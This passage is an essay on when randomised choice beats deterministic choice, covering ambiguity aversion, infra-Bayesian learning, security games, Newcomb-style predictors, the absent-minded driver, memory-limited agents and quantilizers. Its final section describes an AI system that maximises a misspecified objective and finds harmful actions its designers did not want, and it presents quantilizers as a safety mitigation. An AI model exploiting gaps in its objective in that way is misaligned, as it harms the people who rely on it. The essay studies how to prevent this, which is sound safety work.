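In Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, the agent believes that nature moves twice. Before the agent chooses, nature picks a *scenario*, which is itself a set of priors. After the agent has chosen, nature picks one prior from that scenario. A coin protects the agent against nature's first move but not its second. In Ellsberg's urn, its value depends on how much nature has settled beforehand:

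| What nature settles before the toss | Worst chance with either colour | Worst chance with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing within the range 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whether red is at most 0.5 or at least 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The exact proportion of red | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The last row seems right for a real urn, since somebody filled the urn before you tossed the coin. That justifies valuing the plan at $50, but the difficulty remains after the toss, when you know the coin's result and still don't know the proportion.

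If ambiguity-averse people reasoned like Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent, they would like to randomise. Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler tested this in the laboratory in 2011 and found no positive association between ambiguity aversion and a preference for randomising. Some ambiguity-averse subjects even disliked randomising. Perhaps they valued the bets as they would after the coin toss, or did not see that tossing a coin to choose between the bets was a hedge.

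In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) find evidence that subjects' choices reflect an incomplete understanding of the problem. They also find that clarifying the problem moved choices towards those that models of ambiguity aversion predict, which suggests that people find such behaviour appealing on reflection and that greater understanding does not turn them into Bayesians.

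Laboratory methods can also hide the preference. Experimenters often ask a subject many questions and pay for one chosen at random. A subject who bets on red in one question and black in another already has Raiffa's hedge, and so may look like a Bayesian.

### Worlds too complex for a prior

Some alignment researchers want sets of priors for a different reason. Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy developed a theory called *infra-Bayesianism*. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to *nonrealizability*, which occurs when a learner's hypotheses do not include the true environment.

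Most guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the agent has far too little computing power to compute that world exactly. Any family of hypotheses that included an exact description of the world would be too large to use.

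Other agents make the problem worse. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors and H contains only the strategies that repeat one move forever. A good reply is to watch the first move and then keep playing the move that beats it, but that strategy is not in H. If Alice learns to play well against every strategy in H, Bob's assumption about her is false. Enlarging H may not help, because playing well against the larger class may also require a strategy outside it.

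The Bayesian forecaster's guarantee under log loss holds even if every expert is wrong, but it covers only events that the forecaster watches without acting. An agent whose acts determine what it sees can become wrongly confident that an act is bad, never take it again, and so never discover the mistake.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction by Brittany Gelb, also motivates the theory with a thought experiment about Dutch-booking Bayesians, which means getting them to accept bets that together are certain to lose money.

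The proposed remedy is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights without knowing whether its residents will drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is constant, so the city can learn it. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves. The city's hypothesis therefore fixes the average total and allows every split, which makes it a set of probability distributions.

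The city then chooses the settings that work best under the worst split. Suppose each light repeats every 60 seconds. If it is red for r seconds, a driver waits r²/120 seconds on average. With 20 seconds of red on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road, the average waits are 3.3 and 13.3 seconds, and in the worst split everyone drives to the cinema. With 30 seconds of red on each road, residents wait 7.5 seconds on average however they split. The city doesn't need to flip a coin here, because it can compromise between the two roads.

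### Remembering the other branch

An agent with a set of priors has to update it without abandoning its plans, as the owner of the betting ticket did. Infra-Bayesianism handles this by attaching two extra numbers to every prior, a scale λ and an offset b. Under the prior p, a choice with payoff f is worth

λ × E_p[f] + b.

When the agent observes something, it keeps only the part of each prior that fits the observation. It also adds to b the payoff that its plan would have earned on average, under that prior, in the branches the observation ruled out. An ordinary update would discard those branches.

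Ellsberg's urn shows what this changes. Your plan was to bet on red after heads and on black after tails, and the coin has landed heads. For each proportion p, the tails branch would have contributed ½ × 100(1 − p) dollars to the value of the plan. The table compares your options after heads with and without this term, taking the worst p between 0.3 and 0.7:

| Choice after heads | Discarding the tails branch | Keeping the tails branch |
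|---|---|---|
| Keep the bet on red | $30 | $50 |
| Switch to black | $30 | $30 |
| Sell to the dealer for $35 | $35 | $32.50 |

If you keep the tails branch, the plan you made before the toss is still best. Switching to black would mean betting on black whichever way the coin landed, so a low proportion of black balls would hurt you in both branches. The full rule then rescales the values without changing their order.

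A Bayesian with one prior can ignore the tails branch when choosing what to do after heads, because that branch contributes the same amount to every option and so doesn't change their ranking. With several priors, the contribution varies from one prior to another and can change which prior is worst.

The drawback is that your choice after heads depends on what you would have done after tails, even though you know the coin landed heads. This is Garrabrant's answer to the couple who might swap their fallback city and then swap back. Gustafsson's objection applies here too. A dealer offers you $35 for something you would otherwise value at $30, and you refuse because of a branch that can no longer happen.

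*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version of such an agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes. The agent stores only the extreme members of its set (for the urn, the priors 0.3 and 0.7), since only they can determine the worst case. It compares a list of candidate policies, some randomised, chooses the one with the best worst case and draws its action from that policy. When its set has a single member, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

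### Learning which set is true

An agent may not know which set of distributions it faces. Kosoy studied this as a version of the *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees only what the chosen arm produces. Each hypothesis assigns a set of outcome distributions to every arm, and the learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. In each round, the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm, and the outcome is drawn from that distribution.

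The *value* of an arm is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. Regret here is the best arm's value, multiplied by the number of rounds T, minus the learner's expected total reward. If the best arm guarantees an expected reward of 0.6 per round and the learner's expected total over ten rounds is 5, the regret is 6 − 5 = 1. This is a lower standard than regret against experts. Appel and Kosoy chose it because, in some problems with several steps per episode, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

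Tossing a coin between arms does not raise the guarantee in this game, because the adversary moves after the learner has picked an arm. Raiffa's coin helps only if "bet on each colour with probability 1/2" is an arm, so that the adversary responds to the probabilities instead of the result. Kosoy notes that any problem with random choices can be rewritten in this form.

Random draws can still help the learner find a good arm. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm estimates each arm's outcomes using a kind of prediction market among the hypotheses. It then picks its next arm at random, with probabilities chosen so that if some hypothesis implies that the arms it picks are poor choices, their outcomes will help show whether that hypothesis is true.

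The main regret bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, are:

| Source | Problem | Regret | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear constraints on the outcome probabilities | Z²√T | Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses. The bound worsens as the constraints come closer to only grazing the range of possible outcomes |
| Appel and Kosoy | Same | Z√T | Same, with finitely many arms and outcomes and no efficient algorithm |
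| Appel and Kosoy | T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions | H√(S³AT) | The environment must have some permitted behaviour that limits the expected remaining reward to 1. No efficient algorithm |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Arms and outcomes that each fill a ball, with linear rewards and constraints | √T | Runs in polynomial time. The constraints must not graze the ball of outcomes |

For the multi-step problem, the best earlier regret bound grew as T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak's √T bound is the best possible for their problem, up to logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, whose regret must grow at least that fast.

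A simpler version of Kosoy and Pathak's method shows where such bounds come from. The learner keeps a region that represents the outcomes it has learned to expect, and picks the arm with the best worst case within that region. The region starts small, so the early choices are optimistic. The learner plays the chosen arm n times and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it.

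Each surprise enlarges the region so much that only about log n surprises can occur, and each adds regret at most proportional to n. Every other block of n rounds adds about √n, because the average of n noisy outcomes is off by about 1/√n. The total regret over T rounds is about n log n + T/√n. For a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 roughly balance the two terms and keep the regret on the order of 10,000.

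The improved version ends a block as soon as the outcomes have strayed far enough from the region, which reduces the regret to the order of 1,000. According to the paper's disclosure, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement after the researchers gave it their notes.

Small changes to the problem make efficient learning impossible on standard assumptions. Kosoy and Pathak prove that learning becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a *simplex* (the shape formed by all lists of probabilities for a fixed number of results) instead of a ball, if the arms fill a general polytope, or if the constraints take a slightly more complicated form. In each case, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently find the best arm. In a further example, finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

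These results weaken, but do not remove, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. At least one hypothesis must still allow everything the environment does. For the traffic lights, the average total number of trips must in fact be constant.

### Pessimism and the choice of set

Bayesians object that planning for the worst prior can be very expensive. Aryal and colleagues measured this cost with two arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, in an order the agent doesn't know. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has no probability for being in a risky world and plans for the worse case. The table shows median regret, measured here against the best policy for the actual world:

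| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Bayesian's regret | Infra-Bayesian's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The Bayesian does as well as the infra-Bayesian or much better when its prior is accurate, but far worse when its prior is badly wrong. The infra-Bayesian's choices don't depend on how common risky worlds are, so it passes up the better arm even when 99 worlds in 100 are safe.

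One reply is that a learner need not remain pessimistic about everything. Appel and Kosoy point out that if a learner has low regret under every hypothesis, its average reward will be at least close to the highest guarantee that any true hypothesis offers, so it will benefit if a narrow hypothesis with a high guarantee is true. But their bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, and they allow the learner to make mistakes while it finds out which guarantees hold. If one mistake can reduce an agent's reward by 1,000, learning that the world is safe may be too risky.

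A Bayesian can also object to the choice of set. In the small table, widening the range from 0.3–0.7 to 0.2–0.8 changed the best choice from always taking A to taking it a quarter of the time. If someone can't justify 0.5, it is fair to ask how they can justify 0.2 and 0.8.

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, answers that almost nobody would defend giving the chance of rain as 0.50496847. If some imprecision is reasonable, the dispute is only about how much. *Should you go with your best guess?* also asks whether people must always judge one outcome more likely than another, or the two equally likely, and suggests that the answer is sometimes indeterminate. These arguments support using a set of priors but do not determine its limits, and whether the agent should toss a coin can depend on those limits.

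A Bayesian could instead average over the set. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, one arm's chance of paying lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and both can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of paying. It beats Bayesian agents that are certain each arm's chance is at a particular end of its range, but Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would take the second arm too. Choosing between the arms by coin toss has no value here because both can be at their worst at once, whereas in Ellsberg's urn a low chance for red means a high chance for black.

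Averaging a set of priors produces a single prior, so the Bayesian theorem applies again and tossing a coin can't help. But it is hard to decide how to weight the members of the set. Suppose you know only that the proportion of red balls in an urn is between 0.3 and 0.7. If you spread your belief evenly over the proportion, the probability of red is 50%. If you spread it evenly over the ratio of red to black, the probability is about 56%, and if you use the ratio of black to red, it is about 44%. The symmetry between the colours is a good reason to settle on 50% for the urn, but a city that doesn't know how its drivers will react to new traffic lights has no such symmetry.

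## When payoffs depend on the policy

An agent that settles on a single prior can still have a strict reason to toss a coin. The proof that a coin never helps assumes that the probabilities of the states stay the same whichever mixed act the agent chooses. Suppose instead that the state can respond to the mixed act δ, and write p_δ(s) for the probability of state s when the agent uses δ. Then

EU(δ) = Σ p_δ(s) [Σ δ(a) U(a, s)].

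The agent's probabilities now appear both in the average over acts and in the weights on the states. Multiplying the two usually gives a curve instead of a straight line, and a curve can peak at a mixture.

Zollman gives the example of a judgmental acquaintance who offers you a large cookie and a small one. He will think you greedy if you take the large one and falsely modest if you take the small one, but he will think better of you if he sees you toss a coin, so you should toss it. If you could fool him, though, you would do better to toss the coin and take the large cookie however it landed. You benefit from his reaction to the coin, not from the uncertainty itself.

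### A guard and an observer

Suppose one guard has to protect two sites. An attack does 4 units of damage at site A and 1 at site B if the site is unguarded, and none if it is guarded. If the guard covers A with probability q and B otherwise, the expected damage is 4(1 − q) from an attack on A and q from an attack on B.

An attacker who has watched the site for months knows q, but not where the guard will be today. He picks the target where he expects to do more damage. If the guard always covers A, he hits B and causes a loss of 1. If the guard covers A 80% of the time, an attack on either target causes an expected loss of 0.8, and no other schedule keeps the expected loss that low.

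So far this is the maximin calculation again. But now give the guard a prior. With probability e the attacker has observed the schedule, and otherwise he picks a target by tossing a fair coin:

| | Attacker knows the schedule | Attacker picks at random | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5e |
| Guard A 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Randomising is better if 0.5 + 0.5e is more than 0.8, that is, if e exceeds 0.6. Schedules between the two rows give losses in between, and guarding A less than 80% of the time is worse for every e. A Bayesian who thinks the attacker has a 50% chance of knowing the schedule should always guard A, for an expected loss of 0.75. If the Bayesian puts that chance at 90%, always guarding A has an expected loss of 0.95, so randomising is better. The choice depends only on a belief about how well informed the attacker is, and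 does not require pessimism or distrust of the prior.

The attacker must also be unable to see the day's draw. If he can see where the guard is before he strikes, the 80% schedule has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and always guarding A is best again.

Game theorists study problems like this as *Stackelberg security games*, in which a defender commits to a schedule of probabilities and an attacker learns it before choosing a target. These models usually give the two sides separate payoffs, because the attacker may not prefer the target that hurts the defender most. The defender can then benefit from being observed. If the attacker only wants an attack to succeed and doesn't care which site he hits, he will attack whichever site the guard covers less often. A guard who covers A 51% of the time therefore sends him to B, for an expected loss of 0.51.

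If the attacker could not learn the schedule, the guard would be tempted to cover A more often, and the attacker would expect this. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard covers each site half the time and the attacker goes to A one time in five, so the guard's expected loss is 0.8. This guard should therefore publish the schedule, as long as the day's draw stays secret.

### Death in Damascus

A good predictor can respond to a schedule without having watched anyone. In a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, you meet Death in Damascus. He tells you he has an appointment with you tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. He chose the city long ago by predicting where you would be, and his predictions are very good. If you go to the other city, you survive. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0.

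Two theories of rational choice differ on how to use the prediction. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by its consequences and lets the probabilities depend on the act only where the act has a causal influence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). *Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of each state given that you choose the act, so it evaluates the act by how good the news that you chose it would be.

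By the evidential standard, both cities are worth almost nothing, because choosing either is strong evidence that Death is there. By the causal standard, the value of each city depends on where you currently think Death is. If x is the probability that he is in Aleppo, staying in Damascus is worth 10x and leaving for Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x). But deciding to stay gives you evidence that he is in Damascus, which makes leaving look better, and if you then decide to leave, staying looks better for the same reason.

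Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, recommends tossing a fair coin to choose between the cities. He builds on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea that a rational choice should be *ratifiable*, meaning that if you assume you have chosen it, no alternative looks better. Choosing either city outright fails this test, but tossing the coin passes, provided that Death can foresee the probabilities you use but not how the coin lands. You then survive half the time wherever Death goes.

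Harper also describes how someone without a coin could end up with the same odds. Whenever you lean towards one city, the other begins to look better, so your deliberation settles where you are evenly torn. An agent in this state has, in Harper's words, "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device", and if forced to act is as likely to go to one city as to the other.

The same logic applies to rock-paper-scissors against someone who knows you well. Suppose your opponent predicts and beats 60% of your deliberate choices, and otherwise draws or loses with equal probability. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, choosing deliberately gives you an average of −0.4, while rolling a die that your opponent can't foresee gives you 0. If you treat your own inclinations as evidence about your opponent's move, you will strictly prefer the die.

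Zollman attributes the benefit of randomising to the opponent's uncertainty, as in poker. You would be just as happy going to Aleppo for certain if Death did not predict it.

### Paying for the coin

Ahmed, a philosopher whose 2014 book defends evidential decision theory, argued against causal decision theory by adding a fee for the coin. A merchant in Damascus offers, for a small fee d, to toss a coin that even Death can't predict. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets out the calculation. The toss is worth 5 − d. The two cities are worth 10x and 10(1 − x). These values add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more. Causal decision theory therefore ranks one of the cities above the toss, wherever you think Death is. Evidential decision theory recommends paying any fee below 5, and Ahmed thinks it is obviously right to pay a small one.

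You also pay for the coin under *functional decision theory*, which Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein present in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Under this theory, you choose the output of your decision procedure that would lead to the best result, given that an accurate predictor has in effect already worked out that output. Death is waiting in Aleppo if your procedure selects Aleppo, but he has only a half chance of finding you if it selects the coin. Soares and Levinstein use such problems to argue that the causal and evidential theories are both flawed.

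The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the causal theory in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. His defence starts from Harper's point that an evenly torn agent already acts like a coin, and free of charge. The outcome then depends on what Death can foresee. These are the average scores:

| What Death can foresee | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how your indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
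| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how your indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the third row. Schwarz doubts that causal decision theory recommends staying undecided in that case, since indecision means certain death and every option looks better. But no other choice is stable either. If you are sure that you will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo gives you the same half chance of survival without the fee. In Schwarz's more vivid version, the fee is the loss of both your arms. The theory could give no recommendation in such cases, or it could rank the unstable choices, in which case tossing the coin comes first.

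Other replies question the story or the method. Lu argues that we need to explain why Death can predict people so well but not a coin, and that once we do, paying is no longer obviously right. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, criticises a different attempt to rescue the causal theory, in which deliberation ends in a mixed decision. Plommer argues that it calculates expected utilities wrongly in many cases. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, says that how causal theorists should respond to such unstable problems is an open question.

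The dispute is about whether to pay for a coin that Death can't foresee. If Death can foresee it, as in the second and fourth rows, nobody has a reason to pay. An agent can also be mistaken about which row it is in. Suppose it earns 3 whenever it chooses differently from a predictor and loses 1 whenever it chooses the same. If it believes the predictor can't foresee its coin, it expects to earn an average of 1 per round. If the predictor can foresee the coin, the agent loses 1 every round until it learns this from its record.

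### Newcomb's problem with a coin

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who has no wish to harm you fills a closed box according to what he expects you to do. He puts in $1 million if he expects you to take only that box, and nothing if he expects you to also take an open box containing $100. Lu supposes that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking only the closed box is then worth $990,000 by the evidential calculation, and taking both is worth $10,100. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the open box adds $100 either way.

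The usual story says nothing about coins, and what a coin is worth depends entirely on how the predictor treats it. Suppose he always knows your probabilities, and you use a device that takes only the closed box 51% of the time and both boxes otherwise:

| The predictor's rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Fill the box if you are more likely than not to take it alone | $1,000,049 |
| Foresee the draw and fill the box accordingly | $510,049 |
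| Leave the box empty for anyone who randomises | $49 |

Taking only the closed box with certainty pays $1,000,000. Under the top rule, an evidential or functional decision theorist gains $49 more by randomising, because the predictor's response jumps at 50% instead of changing in proportion to the probabilities. When the predictor foresees the draw, the payoff is again linear in the probabilities, so randomising only mixes a good choice with a bad one. Some versions of the problem add the bottom rule to stop people from exploiting the top one. A causal decision theorist never randomises here, because leaving the open box behind always appears to lose $100.

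A problem of Brian Skyrms's, which Harper discusses, is one where causal and evidential agents both randomise but in different proportions. You pick one of three shells, and a predictor has already hidden money under them:

| Prediction | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You pick shell 1 | $0.10 | nothing | nothing |
| You pick shell 2 | nothing | $10 | $100 |
| You pick shell 3 | nothing | $200 | $20 |

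If you must pick a shell outright, shell 1 is the only ratifiable choice, but it pays ten cents, which would be absurd to settle for. Harper answers that a mixture of shells 2 and 3 is also ratifiable. If the predictor's guess matches your probabilities but not your draw, the two shells look equally good when you pick shell 2 two-thirds of the time, and you win $73.33 on average.

An evidential agent can do better still. If it picks shell 2 with probability q, its average winnings are

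10q² + 300q(1 − q) + 20(1 − q)²,

which are highest at q = 13/27, or about 48%, where they reach $82.59. A causal agent can't stop there, because at that point shell 2 looks almost twice as valuable as shell 3, so it leans further towards shell 2 until the difference disappears. It ends up $9 poorer because it ignores the effect of its own probabilities on what the predictor has hidden. Harper's requirement selects choices that the agent has no reason to revise, and these need not be the ones that pay most.

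### The absent-minded driver

The agent's probabilities can also count twice even when nobody is watching or predicting the agent. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver who has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home. The first exit leads somewhere dreadful and is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and driving past both leads to a hotel worth 1. The exits look the same, and at each one the driver can't remember whether there was an earlier one.

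Any deterministic rule has to give the same instruction at both exits. "Leave" yields 0 and "continue" yields 1, so the driver can't get home. If the driver instead continues with probability c at each exit, the chance of getting home is c(1 − c), and the chance of ending up at the hotel is c². The expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The expected payoff is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver knows everything about the road and faces no adversary, so there is no uncertainty about which a prior could be wrong. Yet this random rule's expected payoff is a third higher than that of the best deterministic rule.

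The driver has to draw afresh at each exit. If the driver instead tosses a coin before setting off to decide whether to leave at every exit or continue at every exit, the expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1. A list of draws made in advance, as in the proof for sequences, doesn't help either, because the driver can't tell which entry comes next.

Zollman, who uses slightly different payoffs, calls this perhaps the strongest argument for randomising, but he also finds a problem with it. His driver plans to continue two-thirds of the time at each exit. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two-thirds of trips, so a driver who is at an exit and remembers the plan seems to have a (2/3)/(5/3) = 2/5 chance of being at the second. Leaving now is then worth 4 × 2/5 = 1.6, more than the plan's 4/3. Zollman concludes that the driver can't follow the plan without doing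 something that looks irrational at the time.

However, 4/3 is the plan's expected payoff at the start of the journey. At an exit, following the plan is worth 4/3 if the exit is the first and 2 if it is the second, which averages 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 1.6. If the driver assumes that they will follow the plan at any other exit, then leaving, continuing and tossing the coin are all worth 1.6. The driver therefore has no reason to abandon the plan but, like a player in equilibrium, also has no reason to prefer tossing the coin at that moment. The case for tossing it has to come from the plan as a whole.

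### Copies that must differ

*Attempts to work around Goedel's theorem by using randomness*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it (2011), describes a simpler problem with the same structure. Someone makes two copies of you and asks each for a 0 or a 1, and you win a million dollars if the answers differ. Identical copies that follow a deterministic rule in identical circumstances always give the same answer, so they lose. If each copy independently says 1 with probability r, they win with probability 2r(1 − r), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when r is 1/2.

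Randomising can help even when being different isn't rewarded for its own sake. Harper discusses a game of Reed Richter's in which you expect your partner to reason exactly as you do. If both of you choose the first option, each gets 10. If both choose the second, each loses 1,000. If you choose differently, each gets 100. Choosing the first option for certain therefore gives each of you 10. If you each choose it with probability 92.4%, using separate draws, you each get 16.8 on average, because the chance of getting 100 outweighs the small chance of losing 1,000.

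Larger groups face this problem whenever everyone follows one rule. Zollman takes the example of a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't crowded. Suppose 100 people would enjoy it as long as no more than 60 come. Nobody enjoys the bar if they all go or all stay at home, but if each person goes only when their own coin lands heads, more than 60 come only about 2% of the time. Zollman, following the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, points out that a rule naming who may go would be harder to communicate and would seem unfair. A society can have a good reason to adopt the random rule even if no member has a reason to prefer tossing the coin to simply going.

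Commenters under cousin_it's post asked whether such cases refute Yudkowsky's claim that noise never helps. One of them, saturn, thought the puzzle depended on what counts as an input. A randomised program is a deterministic program connected to a source of random bits. If we count the bits as an input, the two copies have different inputs, so they can give different answers. Another, Tyrrell_McAllister, said much the same about the driver. "Leave with probability 1/3" is really a fixed rule to leave if an outside signal falls in a set that covers a third of the possible signals. The driver with the signal does better because of this extra information.

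This reply correctly implies that another way of telling the copies apart could replace the coin. If the copies wore badges numbered 0 and 1, each could read out its number, and they would win every time instead of half the time. A driver who kept a tally of exits would always get home. Randomness doesn't help if both copies receive the same random string, however good its source, because they then give the same answer. They also give the same answer if each runs its own pseudorandom generator from the same seed, so here a generator can't replace physical coins unless something else first makes the seeds differ.

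Randomness is still useful here, but only because separate draws can come out differently in situations that the agent can't otherwise tell apart. The driver learns nothing from the signal about which exit this is, and each copy learns nothing from the coin about what the other will say, so it is odd to call the signal or the coin information in the usual sense. A Bayesian who knows that it will face the problem, and has no badge or tally, should be willing to pay for the coin, and to pay the same amount whether we describe it as noise or as an extra input.

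### A fixed amount of memory

Icard thinks the driver's predicament is normal. Any agent receives far more data than it can store, so it will constantly be in situations that differ in ways it has forgotten. He considers this the most robust reason to randomise, because it applies even to an agent that has a perfect prior, no opponent and unlimited time to think before it starts.

One of his examples is a trip past 35 stop signs. At each sign there is a 10% chance that a patrol officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping wears out the car, and the wear compounds, so K stops cost 1.1ᴷ in total. The expected costs are:

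| Rule | Needs memory | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 32 signs and skip 3 | Yes | 27.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | No | 27.4 |
| Always stop | No | 28.1 |
| Always skip | No | 71 |

A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't carry out the best plan, but tossing a biased coin at every sign achieves about 70% of the saving that memory would give over always stopping.

The main evidence is a theorem that Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved in 1970. An agent watches a long series of coin flips and has to say which of two hypotheses is true. In Icard's example, the coin lands heads 99% of the time under hypothesis 1 and 90% of the time under hypothesis 2, and the two are equally likely. With unlimited memory the task is easy, because 500 flips should produce about 5 tails under hypothesis 1 and 50 under hypothesis 2. But suppose the agent's memory has only two states,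 "my guess is 1" and "my guess is 2".

It could start with 1 and switch to 2 for good when it first sees tails. This works for a while, but eventually tails will turn up under either hypothesis. It could instead guess 1 after every heads and 2 after every tails, which makes it right 99% of the time under hypothesis 1 and only 10% of the time under hypothesis 2. Hellman and Cover's solution is to switch to 2 on seeing tails, and to return to 1 with a probability of about 3% after each heads:

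| Rule | Correct after 100 flips | After 200 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to 2 for good at the first tails | 68% | 57% | 50% |
| Go by the latest flip | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Return to 1 with probability 3% after each heads | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The random return lets the agent give up a guess gradually. If tails are rare, it usually has time to drift back to 1 before the next one. If they are common, the next one usually comes first. In general, the best probability of returning is

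√[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (p₁p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of heads under the two hypotheses. Here this is 3.35%.

The usual Bayesian proof replaces the random agent with deterministic agents that each store a list of draws. It fails here because an agent with only two states has no room for such a list. A lottery over deterministic two-state agents can't do better than the best of them, which is right 54.5% of the time after 500 flips. The random agent's success rate is not an average of theirs, because it makes a new draw, with a 3% chance, at every heads, and the results of those draws compound.

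More memory can replace the coin. For example, an agent could return to guess 1 after ten heads in a row. This rule is deterministic and right about 78% of the time in the long run, slightly more often than the random rule, but it needs eleven states because the agent has to count the heads. The coin therefore saves nine states but only three bits of memory, since two states need one bit and eleven need four.

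Icard reports that most computer scientists think randomness does not enlarge the class of yes-or-no problems that programs can solve when their memory grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. His argument is compatible with this view because the definition of that class ignores constant factors, so a deterministic program may use several times as many bits as the random program it replaces. Hellman and Cover's theorem, however, fixes the number of states exactly. An agent with a fixed amount of memory can therefore gain from a coin even if programmers could always remove the coin by adding memory.

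Icard's remaining example is a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people ate there this year but can't keep a list of names. A randomly chosen function can assign each customer a fixed number between 0 and 1, and the owner only has to remember the smallest number so far. With 1,000 different customers, the smallest number will typically be around 1/1,000, however often each of them came, so its reciprocal gives a rough estimate. No deterministic method with so little memory gives even an approximate answer for every possible sequence of customers. But this is a worst-case guarantee, so by itself it gives no reason to randomise if the owner has a prior over sequences of customers. The stop signs and the two-state agent are stronger evidence for Icard's thesis because they use ordinary expected utility.

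He also cites an experiment on pigeons by Armando Machado (1993). The birds pecked a left or a right key and received more food the more evenly their pecks covered all possible runs of a given length. For runs of one, alternation is the best strategy, and the pigeons learned it. For runs of two, they learned to repeat left-left-right-right, with slightly more difficulty. For runs of three, the shortest perfect pattern has eight steps, and no bird learned it. Almost all of them produced sequences that several statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tosses. Icard's argument predicts this for an animal that can't hold eight steps in memory. But as he acknowledges, the pattern is also hard to discover, so the experiment doesn't show whether the birds behaved randomly because they couldn't remember the pattern or because they couldn't find it.

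## Quantilizers: randomising against an unknown flaw in the objective

Icard's two-state agent benefits from flipping a coin because its memory is limited. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed randomising because an AI system's designers may be unable to write down everything they care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system built to win money on the stock market, whose utility function doesn't include avoiding a crash. A system that searches hard for the highest score is likely to find actions that score well but that its designers don't want. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

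Taylor's alternative is the *quantilizer*. It needs a utility function, a fraction q, and a *base distribution* over actions that the designers trust, such as the probability that a person would take each action. The quantilizer ranks actions by utility and draws one at random from the best fraction q of the base distribution. It imitates the base distribution when q is 1 and approaches a maximiser as q shrinks towards 0.

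### The guarantee

Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and P(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base distribution and scales it up until the probabilities add up to 1, so

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

Let c(a) be a hidden cost that the utility function omits. It may be zero for some actions but is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

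Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the harm is. If human traders cause a crash once in a billion trades, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 that picks a single trade has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing one.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee has higher expected utility. Every rule with the guarantee must respect the cap on P(a), because if it made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, a cost attached to that action alone would break the guarantee. A quantilizer gets the most utility possible under the cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

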